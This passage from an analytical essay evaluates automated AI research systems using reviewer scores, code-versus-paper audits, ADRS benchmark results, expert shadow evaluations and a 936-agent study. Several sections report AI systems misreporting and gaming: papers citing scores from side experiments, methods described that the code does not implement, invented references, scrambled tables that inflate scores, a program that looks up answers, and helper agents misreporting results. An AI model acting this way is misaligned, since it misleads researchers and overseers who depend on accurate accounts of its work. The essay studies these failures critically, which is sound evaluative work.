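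This is still stronger evidence of useful research than a review score, because the new method and the old one are tested on the same benchmark. The main risk is that some of the gains, especially the small ones, may be luck, since ScientistTwo tries many ideas on each benchmark and keeps the best. Testing the winning methods on new data would show how many of the gains remain.

ScientistTwo's 86 papers averaged 5.7 from SAR. Nam and colleagues also had SAR score the human papers that the problems came from:

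| Source of the problems | Human papers | ScientistTwo's papers |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 5.2 (5 papers) | 5.4 (4 papers) |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 5.5 (38 papers) | 5.6 (33 papers) |
| ICML 2026 spotlights | 6.1 (64 papers) | 5.7 (49 papers) |

FARS's 5.00 is below all six averages. Nam and colleagues state in their abstract that automated reviewers gave ScientistTwo's papers higher average ratings than human papers. This is true of ScholarPeer's ratings, but of SAR's in only two of the three groups. Weighted by the number of papers, the human average across all 107 is about 5.8, slightly above ScientistTwo's 5.7.

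### Can FARS's 5.00 be compared with ScientistTwo's 5.7?

Nam and colleagues didn't include FARS in their comparison of systems, but they did score five of the systems in Analemma's table. Their results were similar:

| System | SAR score in Tang and co-authors | SAR score in Nam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScientist | 4.13 | 4.1 |
| ScientistOne | 4.00 | 4.1 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 3.19 | 3.7 |
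| CycleResearcher | 2.78 | 2.8 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 2.40 | 2.5 |

Four of the five pairs differ by 0.1 points or less. The fifth, AutoResearchClaw, differs by 0.5, but the two teams scored different numbers of its papers (seven and four). SAR therefore seems to have given similar scores in both studies, so FARS and ScientistTwo can be ranked together by SAR score. With this many papers, a gap of 0.7 points is far too large to be due to chance.

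The two sets of papers were produced in different ways, so the gap in scores doesn't mean ScientistTwo is better at research by a similar amount. FARS chose its own questions and wrote up its failures. ScientistTwo received working code and problems that human researchers had already shown to be worth a paper, and it wrote a paper only when it succeeded. If it had also written up its 21 failures, SAR would have had to give them an average of about 2.1 to bring its overall average down to FARS's 5.00. Failed projects would probably score higher than that, so this selection may explain part of the gap but not all. FARS may also have abandoned projects, given the gaps in its numbering.

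ScientistTwo also writes longer papers. One example has 9 figures and 12 tables, including the appendix. FARS is designed to write short papers, and human reviewers often found their experiments too narrow. A ScientistTwo paper cost $3,765 on average, more than three times FARS's $1,120, and took an average of about two and a half days.

The two teams' acceptance rates are even harder to compare than their scores. Tang and co-authors count a paper as accepted by SAR if it scores at least 6, which 1.8 percent of FARS's papers did. Nam and colleagues report that SAR accepted 72.1 percent of ScientistTwo's papers. Those papers averaged 5.7 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so only about 31 percent would be expected to score 6 or more. Nam and colleagues must have used a different rule, so the rates don't show that ScientistTwo is 40 times as likely to write an acceptable paper.

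ScientistTwo's development also shows how revision can raise one reviewer's scores much more than another's. Nam and colleagues scored drafts before and after two rounds of revision based on ScholarPeer's comments. ScholarPeer's average score rose from 5.2 to 7.6, but the average from SAR, a reviewer that ScientistTwo hadn't used, rose only from 5.6 to 5.7. SAR's acceptance rate did improve, from 49.0 to 69.4 percent, so the revisions probably fixed some real weaknesses.

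Nine human reviewers also compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted human-written papers. On a scale where 3.0 meant the two were equal, they gave ScientistTwo 3.5 for its baselines and benchmarks, 2.9 for its methods and 3.0 overall. This is a better result than FARS got from human reviewers, but Nam and colleagues ran the study on their own system, and FARS's reviewers used a different form and scale.

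### Checking papers against their code

Some of the same Google researchers had earlier developed a test of whether a paper's claims match its code and results. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) applied it to their own system and four others, including v2. Each system made three attempts at each of five computing problems, such as scheduling database transactions to finish sooner, which gave 15 papers per system and 75 in total. All the systems used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro.

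The audit has four checks. It checks whether rerunning the code reproduces the reported score, within a margin for random variation. It looks up every reference in academic databases. Language models read the code to see whether it breaks the rules of the task and whether it matches the paper's methods section. The audit repeats these last two checks several times and takes the majority verdict.

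| System | Reported score reproduced | Invented references | Code broke the task's rules | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 1 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

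The first column covers 12 papers per system because one problem's score includes running time, which varies between computers.

A reader could not have noticed most of these faults. One v2 paper reported a score of 25.39, but the code v2 had selected as its solution scored 22.79. The higher number came from a side experiment in which v2 removed part of the method. Four of v2's seven failures had this cause. Luo and colleagues had found a similar habit in v2.

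AutoResearchClaw's papers often described the wrong algorithm because its writing agent couldn't see how the solution worked and invented a description from the experiment's records. About one in five of DeepScientist's references were invented, the highest rate among the systems.

A system can fail a check without making anything up. Meng and colleagues couldn't reproduce several of AutoResearchClaw's scores because files were missing when they reran the code. Most of v2's rule violations arose because its instructions were written for training neural networks and didn't suit these problems. Meng and colleagues advise against comparing v2 with the others on the two checks that language models judged.

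Those judges also make mistakes. They flagged an AI-Researcher solution that raised its score by rearranging the values within each row of a table, which ruined the columns. A DeepScientist solution did the same, but it passed because only two of five judges objected.

ScientistOne did well partly because Meng and colleagues designed it around the same requirements. It links each number in a draft to a line in the experiment's log and checks these links before finishing the paper. Even so, one of its papers described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was an ordinary routing program that used no language model.

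ScientistTwo did better on the same audit when it checked and corrected its own work. Without its correction steps, the method described in the paper matched the code in 39 of 50 papers, and 19 of 1,840 references were invented. With those steps, all 49 papers matched and all 1,814 references were real. However, ScientistTwo fixes a mismatch by rewriting the description of the method, which makes the paper more accurate but doesn't improve the research.

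The audit's main limitation is that it tests whether a paper accurately reports what the system did, not whether the experiment was fair or worth doing. FARS's "Cap-and-Spill" paper might well pass the audit despite its bad baseline.

Meng and colleagues did not audit FARS. They chose open-source systems so that they could adapt each one to the same problems, and FARS is closed-source. *AutoResearch* (2026) also gives several systems the same research objective and audits the files they produce. It includes The AI Scientist and AutoResearchClaw, but not FARS. The nearest equivalent for FARS is the integrity audit in Analemma's human review.

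### Measuring the solution instead of the paper

The five problems in the audit come from ADRS, a benchmark of real problems in computer systems. Each has a program that scores a solution, and a human expert's result to compare it with. This makes it possible to compare how well a system solved the problems with how well its papers scored. The table counts the problems on which the best of a system's three solutions beat the expert:

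| System | Problems on which it beat the expert | ScholarPeer's average rating of its papers (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 5 of 5 | 4.5 |
| DeepScientist | 5 of 5 | 2.5 |
| AI-Researcher | 4 of 5 | 3.4 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 4 of 5 | 2.5 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 5 | 1.9 |

Meng and colleagues write that all five systems matched or exceeded the expert on every problem, but in their own results three of the systems fell short on at least one. One of these gaps was tiny. On a problem about moving data cheaply between cloud data centers, v2's best solution cost 627.11 and the expert's cost 626.24.

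The paper ratings don't reliably reflect the quality of the solutions. DeepScientist beat the expert every time, yet its papers scored no higher than v2's. On transaction scheduling, v2's best solution scored 4,184 to ScientistOne's 3,906, although ScientistOne's papers had much higher ratings overall. The ratings also varied widely for the same system on the same problem. ScholarPeer gave ScientistOne's three papers on balancing work between GPUs ratings of 1, 3 and 8.

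With a 2026 language model, v2 found better solutions than a human expert's on four problems, so the lowest grades that its papers almost uniformly received in the preprint may not reflect what the system can achieve with a newer model. But its papers still misreported their results and scored two points below ScientistOne's. A newer language model alone didn't make v2 good at writing papers, at least on problems it wasn't designed for.

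ADRS is a limited test because the research question and the measure of success are set in advance, so a system only has to improve a number. Taking the best of three attempts also hides how often a system fails. The rearranged tables show that a system can raise its score without solving the problem.

Other benchmarks test different parts of research. FIRE-Bench, which Meng and colleagues mention, tests whether agents can rediscover established findings by running the whole experiment themselves. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) introduces AGENT4SCI, in which general-purpose coding agents try to improve machine learning methods in 11 scientific fields. Every run starts from published code and is audited. According to the paper's survey of earlier benchmarks, agents can match or beat human experts on short, well-defined tasks but fall behind on longer ones.

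Tang and co-authors report no results for FARS on any benchmark of this kind. A good result would show that its experiment stage can produce something that works, which a review of its papers can't establish. A poor result wouldn't necessarily mean that FARS is bad at its own job, because it wasn't built to raise a given score.

### Experts grading their own questions

A benchmark with a fixed score can't test whether a system knows what evidence would answer an open question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tried to test this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) with what they call a shadow evaluation, the experiment described earlier in which researchers graded an AI system's work on their own questions.

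The questions came from two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that weren't yet public, so the agent couldn't find the answers online. One was about controlling a language model's personality traits. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data no longer resembles the old. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in a tool called OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 for the language model, and additional money for GPUs.

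| Criterion | Personality paper | Table-data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Both overall grades are clear rejections, but the agents did much of the work well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed most technical problems without help. Their first ideas resembled the ones the human researchers had started with. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers. Helper agents misreported something on five occasions, and the main agent caught it each time.

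The agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them after a weak result, and settled for something less interesting. In the personality project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. In the other project, the agent tried six approaches in 14 hours, rejected them all, and spent the remaining days arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the human researchers called that conclusion "a huge leap". The agents also used less than half of their language-model budgets.

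FARS's paper on Attention Sorting, whose title overstated its negative result, has a milder version of the same fault. A negative result is useful only if the test was good enough to rule something out.

The experiment also showed weaknesses in automated review. SAR recommended accepting early drafts of these papers. The agents' own reviewing model never accepted a draft, and it identified many of the faults that human experts later raised. But it listed these faults among many minor points, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment. It is unclear how well that model can recognize good research, because it reviewed only bad papers.

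Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They were also among the study's 24 authors, and some members of its core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and have released the reviews and most of the records. No human team attempted the same questions in six days, so the grades don't show how much of the failure was due to the short deadline.

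The agent's software is another possible explanation. Huxiu reports that outside experts thought the agent had too few guardrails, and that stricter control software would have solved some of its problems. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the tool made for it. This agent found a more realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again ran experiments too small to answer the question. Newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

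FARS would be interesting to test this way because it has the stricter control that the critics recommend, which could keep an agent from stopping early or forgetting its instructions. But its fixed order of stages might make it even less likely to return to the question after a failed experiment and try something new.

FARS's existing papers can't settle this, because FARS chose the questions as well as the methods. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents a research direction from a scientist, points out that when an agent picks its own question, a weak paper may be due to a poor idea, poor execution or both. A shadow evaluation rules out a poor idea as the cause, since the experts have already judged the question worth months of their time.

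### What 936 agents produced

The study of 936 AI agents described earlier tested automated research on a much larger scale. According to Maier, 35 laboratories ran the agents for twelve weeks. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but weren't supposed to write code or edit the papers. The agents shared a preprint server and reviewed each other's work, and one laboratory's agents started a journal in the last week.

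The agents were good at finding mistakes when they had access to the code. During a pause in the journal's normal reviewing, its agent editor read the code behind three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to work out. Another agent then checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent.

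Agents that read only the text were much less useful. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions mentioned the weakness. In a separate test, an editor turned 276 criticisms from reviews into programs and ran them on the studies' data. The results overturned the study's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that reviewers had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The criticisms were therefore worth checking, but it took running the code to find out which ones were right.

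The agents were also poor at interpreting results. In 68 percent of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect. An experiment that is too small can miss a real effect, so this is a serious error for any system that publishes many negative results, as FARS does.

Two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 human preprints without seeing who had written them. On a 10-point scale, the agent studies scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigor but 0.39 lower for novelty. This comparison has two large weaknesses. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured process for repeating experiments. The raters also saw only the text, and all 21 text-only judges tested in the same study failed a basic check involving papers with scrambled words.

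Counting what each paper contributed gave a clearer result. The researchers compared 125 agent studies on continual learning with 166 papers on the subject from leading conferences:

| What the paper did | Agent studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a solution that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

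Most of the agent studies found a problem in a test that the agents had built themselves, but didn't solve it. The comparison favors the human papers, because conferences had selected them partly for having new ideas that worked. A fairer comparison would include rejected human papers. But selection is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) also reports that the agents still needed human guidance.

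Tang and Yang (2026) looked for the same weakness at an earlier stage of research. They generated 37,802 research ideas with four agent systems and six language models, and concluded, in the words of their title, that *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. An agent can therefore have trouble finding new directions before it runs an experiment.

Nobody has counted new concepts in FARS's papers in this way, although it wrote nine papers on continual learning. The human reviews suggest FARS may have the same weakness. Reviewers praised its methods in 63.5 percent of reviews and its experiments in 61.0 percent, but its novelty in only 31.9 percent.
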